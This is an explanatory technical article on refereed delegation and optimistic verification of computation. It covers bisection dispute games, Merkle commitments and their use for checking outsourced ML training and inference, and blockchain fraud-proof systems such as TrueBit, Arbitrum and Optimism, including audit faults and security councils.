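# Optimistic and Refereed-Delegation Verification of Machine Learning Computation

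## Checking a computation you cannot afford to rerun

Refereed delegation is a method for getting a correct result from computers one does not trust. A client gives the same job to two or more providers, who each run it and post a result. If the results agree, the client accepts them. If they differ, the providers follow a procedure that narrows their disagreement to one small step of the computation. A referee, who needs very little computing power and may be the client, then runs that step to find out who was wrong. The client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. Optimistic verification uses the same procedure with a single provider, whose result stands unless a challenger who has rerun the job disputes it within a fixed time.

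Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) described refereed delegation for ordinary computer programs. Blockchain developers then used it in systems that handle money. More recently, researchers have adapted it to neural networks, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extended it from running a network to training one.

Suppose a small company wants a language model adapted to its own correspondence. It starts from a freely available model with 8 billion parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers that determine what a network computes. The company needs to train this model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning, but has no hardware that could do it. It therefore orders 1,000 training steps from a data centre it knows only from a website. Some hours later, it receives a file of 8 billion numbers.

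Those numbers may be the result of 1,000 training steps or of only 600, since a provider that stops early saves 40% of the work and the result will look much the same. Arun and colleagues call this a lazy server. They also consider a malicious one, which could tamper with the training data or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. If the company then pays the data centre to run the finished model, the data centre has further ways to save. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the obvious ones. A host can answer with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the 405-billion one that the customer pays for, or it can quantize the model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it takes less memory and runs faster. A host may also switch models because of heavy load rather than greed, sending some requests to whichever model is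 free.

It is hard to say how often providers serve a different model from the one they advertise, because the evidence comes from outside the data centre. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's offer of one model) on OpenRouter, a marketplace where prices for the same model differ up to thirtyfold. It identified models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Ninety-two endpoints matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one appeared to be the right model with its reasoning mode off, and two remained unresolved. The fourth, sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, identified itself as Google's Gemma 4 and billed for exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 would count (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, and did not address the token counts.

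Unofficial resellers do much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 where the official service is expensive or unavailable. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed an identity test, and a Gemini model that scored 83.82% on a medical benchmark through Google's own service scored about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a mismatch does not prove intent to deceive. Even so, the two audits suggest that outright substitution is uncommon on an open marketplace but common among unofficial resellers.

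Lower precision can be harder to detect. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosting services, compared 19 endpoints for one open model. The six that used 8-bit numbers scored on average 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on another than the 16-bit ones. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of a full-precision model from that of its 8-bit version, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. *DiFR* (2025), a study of several hosts of one Llama model, attributes divergence from the reference either to degraded service or to a harmless cause such as a different template for formatting the conversation.

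A more basic limit of these tests is that they estimate which model usually answers but do not show whether the provider computed any particular answer correctly. They also need a trusted copy of the model to compare with, and nobody has one for the company's fine-tuned model, because the job was to create it.

The company has five ways to check the work itself. It could rerun the job, but it hired the data centre to avoid doing that. It could order the job from several data centres and take a majority vote, which multiplies the bill and fails if most of them cheat. It could require trusted hardware, a processor with a sealed compartment that signs a statement of which program it ran, but it would then have to trust the chip's maker and the seal. It could require a validity proof, a cryptographic certificate that is quick to check but that Arun and colleagues estimated takes at least 10,000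 times as much computation to produce as the job itself. Or it could hire rival providers and let them dispute each other's results, which means paying for the job at least twice but works if at least one of them is honest.

The last option still requires somebody to decide between the rivals. This is possible because a long computation is a chain of small steps, so two parties who start from the same state and finish in different ones must have diverged at some particular step. Finding that step requires a way to hold each party to its claims about what was in memory along the way, without sending the memory itself.

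### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A provider who sends the client a hash is therefore committed to one file. If the provider later reveals the file, anyone can hash it and compare the result, so the provider cannot substitute another file without detection.

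A state hash is a 32-byte fingerprint of everything a computation needs to continue from a given moment. In a model with eight billion weights, stored at four bytes each, the weights alone fill 32 gigabytes. During training, the rule that adjusts the weights (the optimizer) usually keeps two more numbers for each weight, which brings the total to 96 gigabytes. Arun and colleagues hashed all of this for a model of that size in about 15 seconds on a machine with an Apple M3 chip.

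A single hash has one drawback. To show that a certain number was in the file, the provider must send the whole file, since the client cannot recompute the hash from a part. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing in layers. Suppose the model has four blocks of weights, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function. The provider hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the pair of pairs:

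- leaves: a = H(A), b = H(B), c = H(C), d = H(D)
- middle: ab = H(a, b), cd = H(c, d)
- root: r = H(ab, cd)

The client stores only r. If it later needs block C, the provider sends C together with d and ab. The client computes c from C, then cd from c and d, then the root from ab and cd, and checks that the root equals r. It never sees A, B or D. A provider that sends an altered C would need values for d and ab that still lead to r, which would require finding two different inputs with the same hash.

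With four leaves, the proof takes two extra hashes, and each doubling of the number of leaves adds one. For a tree over 4,096 blocks, the proof takes twelve extra hashes, or 384 bytes.

The Merkle root only guarantees that the provider must stick to the same weights for the rest of the dispute. A provider can build a valid Merkle tree over worthless weights, and every proof from it will check out.

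### Operators, training steps and checkpoints

A computer runs a neural network as a list of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Each operation is called an operator, and it may be a matrix multiplication, an addition, or a function applied to every number in an array. A very small classifier might have three operators, which multiply its input by a matrix of weights, add a second set of weights, and apply softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. The network's computation graph has an arrow from each operator to every operator that uses its output.

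The arrows never form a cycle, so the operators can be numbered so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Once everyone agrees on the numbering, two people who disagree about an operator can identify it by its number, such as operator 1,204. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports only 1,000 to 5,000 operators in each of four models, including an image generator and a language model with 8 billion parameters.

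Yao and colleagues put both the weights and the computation graph into Merkle trees before the model runs. A quantized copy of the model has a different weight root from the original, and a network with a missing layer has a different graph root, so the two roots identify the model the provider has promised to run. A dispute is still needed to determine whether the provider ran that model.

Inference means running a trained network. The machine goes through the graph once from input to output (a forward pass) without changing the weights. A language model runs one forward pass for each token it generates, so a reply of a few hundred tokens takes a few hundred passes.

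Training changes the weights in steps. In each step, the machine runs a forward pass on a small batch of examples and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then runs a backward pass, which computes how a small change to each weight would affect this error, and the optimizer uses the result to adjust the weights. Arun and colleagues write the backward pass and the optimizer's update as operators too, so one graph covers the whole step.

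Each step produces a checkpoint, which consists of the new weights and the optimizer's state. A run of n steps is a chain of checkpoints, C₀ → C₁ → … → Cₙ, where C₀ is the model the client supplied and each arrow is one pass through the larger graph. The company in the example paid for C₁₀₀₀, but a lazy provider would deliver C₆₀₀ and claim it was C₁₀₀₀.

For a dispute to mean anything, the order has to leave the provider no choices. In the set-up of *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning, the model's owner publishes the starting checkpoint, the dataset, the training policy and the number of steps, along with whatever else one needs to replay the run, such as the source of the random numbers. Had the owner left the order of the examples open, two honest providers could shuffle them differently and finish with different weights, and the difference would prove nothing against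 either. (Even with all of this fixed, different graphics processors may round the same sum differently in its last digits.)

### Smart contracts and optimism

Blockchains faced the problem of delegated computation before machine learning did, and in a starker form. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for running programs, is a network of computers that keep a common ledger. Programs on that ledger are called smart contracts. Every computer that checks the ledger runs the contracts itself, so users need not trust any one computer, and a contract can hold money and pay it out by rule. But this repetition makes every operation expensive. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas and limits how much each block of transactions may use. The limit has risen from 30 million to 60 million, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *protocol priorities update 2026* (2026).

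A neural network needs far more computation than a block can hold. One forward pass of the 8-billion-parameter model that Yao and colleagues tested took 485 billion arithmetic operations. Even if one unit of gas covered one such operation, and in fact it covers less, that single pass would fill about 8,000 blocks. Ethereum's contracts also have no built-in arithmetic for the floating-point numbers that neural networks use. A smart contract is a trusted computer with very little capacity, so it is well suited to being the referee but cannot practically be the provider.

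Ethereum's developers faced the same problem with ordinary payments, and one solution was the rollup. According to ethereum.org's guide *Optimistic Rollups*, an operator (here a company or person, not a neural network operator) executes a large batch of transactions on its own machines. It then posts the transaction data to Ethereum, along with the Merkle root of the resulting account balances. The contract stores the new root without rerunning the transactions.

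Two rules discourage the operator from posting a false result. It must first deposit money as a bond, which the contract takes ("slashes") if the result proves wrong. The result also becomes final only after a challenge window, about seven days for these rollups, during which anyone can rerun the batch from the published data and dispute the root. The contract settles a dispute by executing one disputed step, which is small enough for it to run.

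The name "optimistic" comes from the starting assumption that a posted result is right. The contract requires no evidence for the result, whereas the operator of a zero-knowledge rollup must supply a validity proof with every batch. As long as nobody cheats, the scheme costs little more than posting the result. The drawback is that a user who wants to move money from the rollup back to Ethereum has to wait out the challenge window or pay somebody to advance the sum.

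Yao and colleagues apply the same arrangement to inference. Their provider runs the model and posts a single hash that covers the root of the weights, the root of the graph, the input, the output, and a note of the hardware, software versions and length of the challenge window. Recording the hash on an Ethereum test network used about 226,000 units of gas, less than half a percent of what a block allows. The contract pays the provider unless somebody objects in time, in which case it freezes the provider's bond and the dispute begins.

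None of this strictly needs a blockchain. Yao and colleagues note that any trusted coordinator could keep the records and hold the deposits. In the scheme of Arun and colleagues, the client can be the referee, because at the end it has to execute only one operator, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources of running the whole model. The company in the example could do that on an office computer, but it still needs someone else, with the right hardware and a reason to do so, to rerun the thousand training steps.

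## How a dispute is narrowed to one step, and why the honest party wins

Theorists asked what a weak referee can learn from rival experts well before companies rented computing power over the internet. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990; presented at a conference in 1988) compares the problem to a trial. Two lawyers know every detail of a case, and the judge has little time to learn it. One lawyer wants the judge to get the facts right because they favour his client. The other wants to mislead the judge, who does not know which lawyer to believe.

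Their solution makes the experts play a game against each other. In a board game that must end after a moderate number of moves, working out which side wins from a given position under perfect play can take an astronomically long time. The referee instead asks two oracles (experts with unlimited computing power), at least one of which tells the truth. If one answers White and the other Black, the referee makes each play the side it named, checks that every move is legal, and sees who wins. The truthful oracle wins because it named the side that can force a win and knows how to force it.

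Feige and colleagues proved that a referee can settle every problem in PSPACE this way. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes. They also proved that the referee cannot settle any problem outside PSPACE if the cheat hears each of the truthful oracle's messages before sending its own. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveyed several variants in which every participant sees every move, including one where a coin-tosser replaces one of the experts. In each variant, the problems that can be settled are again those in PSPACE.

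A referee who talks to each expert in private can settle more problems. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in "Making Games Short" (1997) that such a referee can settle every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. According to the complexity-class catalogue in *Class Description*, the referee can settle no problems outside EXP.

These theorems are of little use to a company that has ordered 1,000 training steps, because its data centres can run the job but do not have unlimited computing power. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) point out in *Outsourcing Computation* that Feige and Kilian's game puts a heavy burden on the honest prover.

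In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum presented a protocol with a much smaller burden. It covers any program that runs in a reasonable time, and it needs only one honest server. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the program's length. The protocol works with any hash function for which nobody can find collisions (two inputs with the same hash). They also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on live cloud servers.

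The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a protocol that needs only one round and no hash function. But it covers a narrower class of computations, roughly those that many processors can finish very quickly in parallel. Optimistic rollups use the hash-based idea, which *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) summarises as claiming a state hash, narrowing the dispute by bisection, and then executing a single step.

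### States, steps and claims

Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, give exact definitions for an ordinary computer. The state S is everything the machine holds at one moment: its memory, its drives, and its registers (the processor's small internal stores). The program sits in memory, so it belongs to the state too. A function called STEP executes the next instruction and turns each state into its successor:

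Sᵢ₊₁ = STEP(Sᵢ)

The machine must be deterministic and self-contained, so that nothing outside it, such as a clock or a network connection, can affect the run. The starting state S₀ then determines the whole run. The run ends when it reaches a state that STEP leaves unchanged, so a party whose program halted after 900 instructions can still answer a question about instruction 1,000 by repeating its last state.

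The state hash Mᵢ is the root of a Merkle tree over all the words in Sᵢ. A party's claim is the hash of its final state. Before the job starts, the referee and the providers must agree on S₀ and STEP. They can choose how much work one step contains, as long as the referee can execute the step.

In a toy example, the computer's state is a single number, so hashes aren't needed yet. STEP triples the number, adds one, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. The run starts at 7 and takes eight steps. Provider A computes honestly, while Provider B writes 14 instead of 13 at step 6 and calculates correctly from there.

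| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 7 | 22 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 20 |
| Provider B | 7 | 22 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 43 | 29 |

A claims 20 and B claims 29. The referee has seen nothing but these two numbers and the starting value, and it can afford to calculate only one step. It therefore asks both providers for the number halfway through the disputed stretch, and repeats this until a single step is left:

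1. After step 4, both say 1. The referee now looks only at steps 5 to 8.
2. After step 6, A says 13 and B says 14. That leaves steps 5 and 6.
3. After step 5, both say 4. Only step 6 is left.

Both providers accept that step 6 starts from 4 but disagree about its result. The referee calculates 3·4 + 1 = 13, so B loses.

B might anticipate this and lie in round 2 by answering 13, as A does. The referee then moves on to steps 7 and 8, where B has to get from 13 to 29. If B says 40 after step 7, the dispute comes down to step 8, and the referee computes 3·40 + 1 = 121, which reduces to 20, not 29. If B says 43, the dispute comes down to step 7, and the referee computes 3·13 + 1 = 40, not 43. B is caught in both cases, and the lie only changes which step the referee checks.

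### Why the honest party wins

The referee tracks two positions, l and r. The parties agree on the state after step l and disagree on the state after step r. At the start, l = 0, because both accept the starting state, and r = n, the last step, because their claims differ. The parties must therefore first diverge at some step after step l and no later than step r.

In each round the referee asks both parties for the state at the midpoint m. If the answers match, the referee moves l up to m. If they differ, it moves r down to m. In both cases the parties still agree at l and disagree at r, and the interval from l to r is half as long. The game stops when r = l + 1.

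Suppose that A is honest. A has reported only states that it actually computed, so the state that both parties accept at l is the true one, Sₗ. One step later, A reports STEP(Sₗ) and B reports something else. The referee calculates STEP(Sₗ) and gets A's answer, so A wins. A wins however B chose its answers, even if B has a faster computer, knows in advance what A will report, or invents numbers as it goes along.

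The search finds a false step of B's, but not necessarily the first one. If B had also written 5 instead of 67 after step 2 but returned to A's numbers by step 4, the answers at the first midpoint would still have matched, and the referee would never have looked at step 2. Missing that step does no harm, because one false step is enough to rule against B.

A real computer's state may fill many gigabytes, so the parties send state hashes, and the referee must check one step without having seen the machine's memory. Nehab and Teixeira solve this with an access log, which lists every word that the disputed instruction reads or writes. Suppose the instruction adds the words at addresses 5 and 9 and stores the sum at address 12. Apart from the reads that fetch the instruction, the log has three entries, each containing an address, the word stored there before the access, and a Merkle proof for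 that word.

For each of the two reads, the referee checks the word and its proof against the state hash both parties accepted. For the write, it checks the old word at address 12 in the same way, replaces it with the sum, and recomputes the root from the same neighbouring hashes to get the new state's hash. In a memory of about four billion words, each proof contains 32 hashes and is one kilobyte, so the referee handles a few kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for the providers.

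The referee needs the log from only one party. If it asks B, then B wins if the log leads to the hash B claimed, and loses otherwise. This is fair because an honest party can always supply a log that leads to its own claim, and a cheat could do so only by finding a collision in the hash function.

The same halving can be applied to the terms of a sum instead of to steps in time. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses it to check a sum with very many terms, as part of a method for deciding which of two models is more accurate. One prover states the total and the totals of two halves. If the overall total is false, at least one half's total must be false too, or the two would not add up to it. The other prover points to a half with a false total, and they continue with that half until one term is left, which the referee calculates. A sum of a billion terms takes thirty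 rounds.

### What a dispute costs

Narrowing a dispute over n steps to a single step by repeated halving takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. The company's 1,000 training steps would take ten rounds. Yao and colleagues' forward pass of 485 billion arithmetic operations would take 39 if each operation counted as a step.

The referee can save rounds by splitting the stretch into N parts. Each party then sends N − 1 intermediate hashes per round, and the referee looks for the first one on which they differ. The part that ends there begins in agreement and ends in disagreement, so the proof carries over unchanged. The number of rounds falls to log_N n, but the parties send more data. For a run of 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰) and hashes of 32 bytes, the figures are:

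| Parts per round | Rounds | Hashes sent by each party | Data sent by each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 960 bytes |
| 32 | 4 | 124 | about 4 kB |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,046 | about 65 kB |

Rounds are slow because the referee has to give each party time to answer. If it allows a day per round, a dispute over this run takes twenty days when each round halves the disputed steps and two days when each round splits them into 1,024 parts. The referee does very little computing, since it only compares hashes and executes one step at the end. According to Nehab and Teixeira, the work for that step is proportional to the logarithm of the memory size.

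The honest party has already run the whole job once, but in a dispute it needs the state at each midpoint. If it saved none of these states, it can recompute them from the last state that both parties accepted. It reruns half of the job in the first round, up to a quarter in the second, and so on, for a total of less than one full run. It must also hash its memory once per round. At the 15 seconds per hash that Arun and colleagues measured for an 8-billion-parameter model, ten rounds of hashing take two and a half minutes. Hashing after every step of the original run would avoid the rerun, but for 1,000 steps it would take more than four hours.

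If the claims match, each provider has only done the job once and hashed one final state.

### More than two parties

Feige and colleagues already had a method for more than two oracles. When the answers differ, the referee picks two oracles who disagree, has them play the game, and discards the loser, repeating this until all the remaining answers are the same. A truthful oracle never loses, so the final answer must be its answer. With p oracles, the referee needs at most p − 1 games.

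Canetti, Riva and Rothblum offered two ways to organise a contest among several parties, as Nehab and colleagues describe. The parties can play games one after another, each eliminating one cheat, or each party can play everyone it disagrees with at once. Both work well against one or two cheats. Against a thousand, with ten rounds of questions per game, the sequential version takes 10,000 rounds, while the simultaneous version requires the honest party to play a thousand games at once. On a blockchain, a single adversary can pose as all thousand cheats (a Sybil attack).

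It would help if the cheats could knock each other out. The referee could then group the parties by their answers, let anybody defend any answer, and strike out an answer as soon as somebody loses with it. But a cheat could claim the right answer and defend it badly on purpose. In the toy example, a third provider could post 20, say 2 instead of 1 after step 4, and lose. If the referee then struck out the answer 20, it would strike out A's correct result as well. Feige and colleagues noticed this trick in 1988, and Nehab and colleagues call it a false flag attack. For this reason the referee has to discard players and not answers, and the honest party has to defend its claim in person. (Nehab and Teixeira found a way around this, with claims that commit to the whole history of the run.)

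### If nobody is honest

If two providers both post the wrong answer 29, the referee accepts it without calculating anything, because they don't disagree. The payment scheme of Kong and colleagues also pays both providers. The scheme is meant to discourage such agreements by offering a large reward to a provider who breaks one, but the referee itself cannot detect the error.

A dispute between two cheating providers does not guarantee a correct result either. Suppose provider C writes 5 instead of 67 at step 2 of the toy example and calculates correctly from there, ending at 70. If A is absent, the dispute is between C and B, whose result is 29. Their values differ after step 4 (1 for B, 49 for C) and after step 2 (67 for B, 5 for C), but both have 22 after step 1. The referee therefore recomputes step 2, gets 3·22 + 1 = 67, and rules against C. The referee has followed the procedure correctly,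 but it accepts B's wrong result because nobody challenged B's error at step 6.

Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* that winning a game does not prove the winner right, since the loser may have played badly or given up on purpose. Optimistic rollups therefore accept a result only after all challenges have ended, so an honest challenger can still defeat a wrong result that has survived a game against a dishonest one. If no honest challenger appears before the challenge window closes, the wrong result becomes final.

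### What the proof assumes

The honest party's victory depends on six premises.

1. There is one agreed deterministic program. Both parties apply the same STEP to the same starting state, and every honest machine gets the same result to the last bit. Otherwise two honest parties can end up in a dispute, and the referee will convict one of them. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman note that the known protocols for refereed delegation are meant for fully specified, deterministic computations whose inputs the verifier can read in full.

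2. The data are available. A challenger can recompute the job only if it can get the program, the starting state and all the inputs. A hash of the training data is no substitute, because nobody can train a model on a hash.

3. At least one honest party recomputes the job and disputes every wrong result. A party that copies another provider's answer to save effort does not count, even if it never intends to cheat.

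4. That party can pay for all its moves and deliver them in time. The referee has to set deadlines, or a cheat could stall forever by not answering. But deadlines allow an adversary to win by holding up the honest party's messages, and on Ethereum the designers of such games usually assume that it can do this for up to a week in total. Nehab and colleagues also count transaction fees, computing power and deposits among the things that an honest party can run out of. They go so far as to define an honest player by the resources it commits and not as a person.

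5. The referee is correct. Its version of STEP must match the one that the providers used, and it must apply the rules of the game without error. Capretto and colleagues wrote about 5,000 lines for Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that honest players win their games about batches of transactions. As far as they know, nobody has done this for the more complicated games that optimistic rollups use. A faulty referee could reject correct results as well as let wrong ones through.

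6. The hashes are binding. If a cheat could find two states with the same hash, it could agree with the honest party on the hash before the disputed step and then give the referee an access log from a different state.

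## Fraud proofs on blockchains: TrueBit, Arbitrum and Optimism

The honest party wins a dispute only if the referee executes the last step correctly. When the referee is a smart contract, it must be able to execute any single instruction of a chosen computer, using little enough gas to run on Ethereum. TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computation from Ethereum contracts, was an early design of this kind. Arbitrum and Optimism are optimistic rollups that use such referees to protect their users' funds.

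### TrueBit's verification game

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, explain their game with a matrix multiplication. Each entry of the result is a sum of products. Suppose one entry should be 2·4 + 3·1 + 1·5 = 16, but the provider posted 17. The challenger names the entry and posts the running totals 0, 8, 11 and 16. The referee checks that the totals start at 0 and do not end at the provider's 17. The provider must then point to a total that does not follow from the one before it, and loses because there is none.

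If the provider had posted the correct answer, 16, and the challenger disputed it, the challenger's totals would end at a different number. At least one of those totals would be wrong, and the provider could point to it. The referee could check that total with one multiplication and one addition, whereas multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications.

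For general programs, TrueBit splits the run into parts. In each round, the provider posts c state hashes, evenly spaced over the disputed stretch, and the challenger replies with only the number of the first hash that differs from its own. With c = 32, the challenger sends four numbers between 1 and 32 in a dispute over 1,048,576 steps. At the end, the referee executes the disputed step using the provider's Merkle proofs. If the challenger objected to a correct hash, the provider will have executed that step correctly. Either party loses if it misses a deadline.

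### A machine that a contract can imitate

Teutsch and Reitwießner had to choose which instruction set the referee would use. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had used Intel's x86, which most personal computers run. Teutsch and Reitwießner considered x86 far too complicated, because even a slight difference between two emulators could cost an honest party its deposit. They first chose Lanai, a simpler instruction set from Google. They later moved to WebAssembly, which web browsers can run, partly because Google controlled Lanai and Lanai's development seemed to have slowed.

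TrueBit requires that Ethereum can execute each step within the gas limit and that a description of the change the step makes fits into one transaction. WebAssembly comes close to meeting these requirements but does not always do so, so TrueBit's interpreter divides each instruction into smaller steps that each access only one data structure. TrueBit uses this approach instead of translating WebAssembly into simpler instructions to reduce the risk of a compiler error.

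*Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018) presents a new machine that keeps data in tuples instead of one large memory. With one large memory, the proof for a word grows with the size of the memory, which is why Nehab and Teixeira's example needed 32 hashes per word. A tuple is a list of up to eight values, which can themselves be tuples. The machine never alters a tuple after creating it, so it can compute the tuple's hash once and reuse it. The machine's state has five parts: the instructions still to run, a stack of values to work on, a second stack that records where to return after a procedure call, a constant, and a register.

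Suppose the next instruction adds the top two values on the stack, 5 and 3. The check then goes as follows:

1. The provider sends the hashes of the five parts, and the referee checks that together they give the agreed state hash.
2. The provider reveals the next instruction, an addition, with the hash of the instructions after it. It also reveals the 5 and the 3, with the hash of the stack below them. The referee checks these against the hashes of the two parts.
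3. The referee computes 8, places it on top of the hash of the remaining stack, and removes the addition from the instructions.
4. It computes the new state hash and compares it with the one that the provider claimed.

The referee never sees the rest of the program or the data. According to *Introducing Arbitrum, a new layer 2 solution*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, such proofs usually take about 200 bytes and always less than 500. However, programs become longer. A program that needs a large memory must build it as a tree of tuples, and reaching one of four billion words in such a tree takes at least 11 reads. This hardly lengthens a dispute, since a program 11 times as long needs at most four more rounds of halving.

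Kalodner and colleagues tested their prototype on a program that repeatedly computed SHA-256 hashes. On a 2013 laptop, it computed 970,000 hashes a second, compared with 1.7 million for native code (instructions that the laptop's processor runs directly). Ethereum could compute about 1,600 a second. The test favored the prototype because its machine has a single instruction for hashing, which runs as native code.

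Optimism's machine, Cannon, emulates a 32-bit MIPS processor, a simple and much older design. Each step is one MIPS instruction, which the contract executes using the processor's registers and a set of Merkle proofs much like Nehab and Teixeira's access log.

### Compiling the same program twice

Imitating a machine one instruction at a time and hashing its state along the way is slow. Developers avoid most of this work by compiling the same source code twice, once to run directly on ordinary servers and once for the machine that the referee imitates. The provider and the challenger both run the server version first. If their results differ, they run the slower version and bisect its steps.

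TrueBit's users would write tasks in C, C++ or Rust and run them natively, but the correct answer would be the output of the version compiled for the referee's machine. Optimism's developers write their software in Go and compile it for MIPS. Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, has since replaced the tuple machine and now compiles its software both to native code and to a variant of WebAssembly.

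The fast and slow versions must give the same result for every input. Otherwise an honest provider who ran the fast version could lose its bond, because the slow version decides the dispute. Even a time limit can cause a mismatch. In TrueBit, each task has a maximum number of steps, and the right answer is "error" if the slow machine would exceed it. The fast version therefore has to work out how many steps the slow one would have taken.

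The compiler may also be at fault. Mofi, an engineer at Optimism developer OP Labs, writes in *Upgrade Proposal #10* (2024) that Optimism trusts the Go compiler to produce proper MIPS programs. OP Labs declined to fix problems that auditors had reported improper MIPS programs could cause, because it considered them out of scope.

A dispute still requires running the slow version, which limits how large the job can be. If the slow machine takes a hundred times as long, a ten-hour job takes about six weeks, far longer than a seven-day challenge window. Optimism's game therefore first narrows the dispute to one block of transactions, so the parties only have to run Cannon on that block.

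Memory is a tighter limit. Cannon has about 1.1 gigabytes of memory and ran out on one of Optimism's test networks. The weights of the company's 8-billion-parameter model alone would need about thirty times that much. Teutsch and Reitwießner expected their general game to become inefficient for very large tasks, and suggested specialised games for particular kinds of computation, such as the one for matrix multiplication.

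### Who may challenge

TrueBit lets anyone who pays a deposit challenge a result, because a contract may rely on a result long after it was posted, and the contract's users may not have been there to check it. Teutsch and Reitwießner also doubted that anyone would check results without being paid, so they planned to insert occasional errors deliberately and pay jackpots to those who found them.

In the 2018 design of Arbitrum, whoever sets up a program also names its managers. If all the managers sign a new state hash, the referee accepts it at once. Otherwise a single manager can post a new hash with a deposit, and only another manager can challenge it. One honest manager is enough to stop a false result. People who trust none of the managers should not rely on the program, but they can ask to be made managers when it is set up.

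Kalodner and colleagues also guarded against a challenger who loses on purpose. A challenged result does not become final even if its author wins the game. The author has to post it again, which gives an honest manager another chance to object.

After Arbitrum became a rollup, only validators on an approved list could take part in disputes, according to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*. The BoLD protocol opened disputes to everyone and limits how long dishonest parties can delay a result. Arbitrum launched it on a test network on 11 December 2024 and on its two public chains, Arbitrum One and Arbitrum Nova, on 12 February 2025.

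Optimism had opened its disputes to the public eight months earlier, on 10 June 2024. *Permissionless Fault Proofs and Stage 1 Arrive to the OP Stack* (2024) announced that any user could now challenge an invalid withdrawal. Two months later, the Optimism Foundation closed disputes to the public again.

### The faults in Optimism's referee

Three security audits had found faults in the dispute system. On 17 August, The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024) reported the suspension. From then on, only a trusted proposer run by OP Labs could post results. Mofi writes that nobody had exploited the faults and that users' money was never at risk. Even so, several of them could have affected who won a dispute:

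- Cannon did not check the bounds when a program asked for more memory. An address could run past the end of memory and start again at zero, where the program's own code was stored. An attacker might then have made the machine run different code. The auditors did not demonstrate such an attack, and OP Labs thought that protections in Go made it infeasible.
- The game passed the wrong block number to Cannon. If an honest provider had posted the correct result for block 13, an attacker could have countered it with a run that went on to block 14.
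- Cannon got one instruction wrong. This instruction shifts the bits of a number to the right by a distance stored in a register. A real MIPS processor uses only the lowest five bits of the distance, so a distance of 33 means 1. Optimism's version did not discard the other bits.
- Some operations, such as recovering the signer of a transaction, are too expensive to imitate in MIPS. Cannon gets their results from a separate contract, which uses Ethereum's built-in versions. An attacker could call this contract with too little gas, so that the operation failed and the failure overwrote the correct result. The game could then reach the wrong outcome.

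Only the shift error was a mistake in the arithmetic of a step. The wrong block number and the overwritten result would have led to a wrong ruling even if the referee executed every instruction perfectly, because they gave it the wrong job or the wrong data. A correct ruling therefore depends on the surrounding contracts, the machine's memory management and the compiler, as well as on STEP.

According to a reply in the discussion of *Upgrade Proposal #10*, the upgrade fixed three issues that all three audits had missed. OP Labs did not have the fixes audited, arguing that it could easily recover from any new bug by suspending the system again. One participant in the discussion objected that known bugs should not be fixed without an audit, since the fixes might introduce others.

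The suspension also delayed users by invalidating withdrawals still in the challenge window. Mofi calculated that a withdrawal begun six days before the upgrade would take 13 days in total. OP Labs scheduled the upgrade, which would also reopen disputes to everyone, for 11 September 2024.

### The councils behind the contract

The Foundation could suspend the system because its designers had planned for a faulty referee. Optimism's Guardian role can pause withdrawals, cancel individual dispute games, or switch to the trusted proposer. The Foundation exercises these powers as deputy, and a Security Council can revoke its authority. The 2024 upgrade proposal also let the Guardian reset the starting point for new disputes in case a false result won a game, but only to a result that an earlier game had upheld.

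Arbitrum has a similar safeguard. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, BoLD allows two challenge periods of 6.4 days each, followed by two days in which Arbitrum's Security Council can intervene. Nine of the council's twelve members can take emergency action, according to Blockworks' *Arbitrum Token Transparency Filing*.

These powers weaken the guarantee that one honest party is enough. Nine dishonest members of Arbitrum's council could use the emergency powers to approve a false result, no matter how well an honest challenger played. Four members who refused to act could block an emergency repair. As long as bugs are rare, the arrangement makes fraud harder, because an outside attacker needs both a bug and a council that fails to respond. But a participant in the Optimism discussion argued that if the system were often in its fallback mode, its safety would mostly depend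 on the council's honesty. Opening disputes to everyone would then achieve little.

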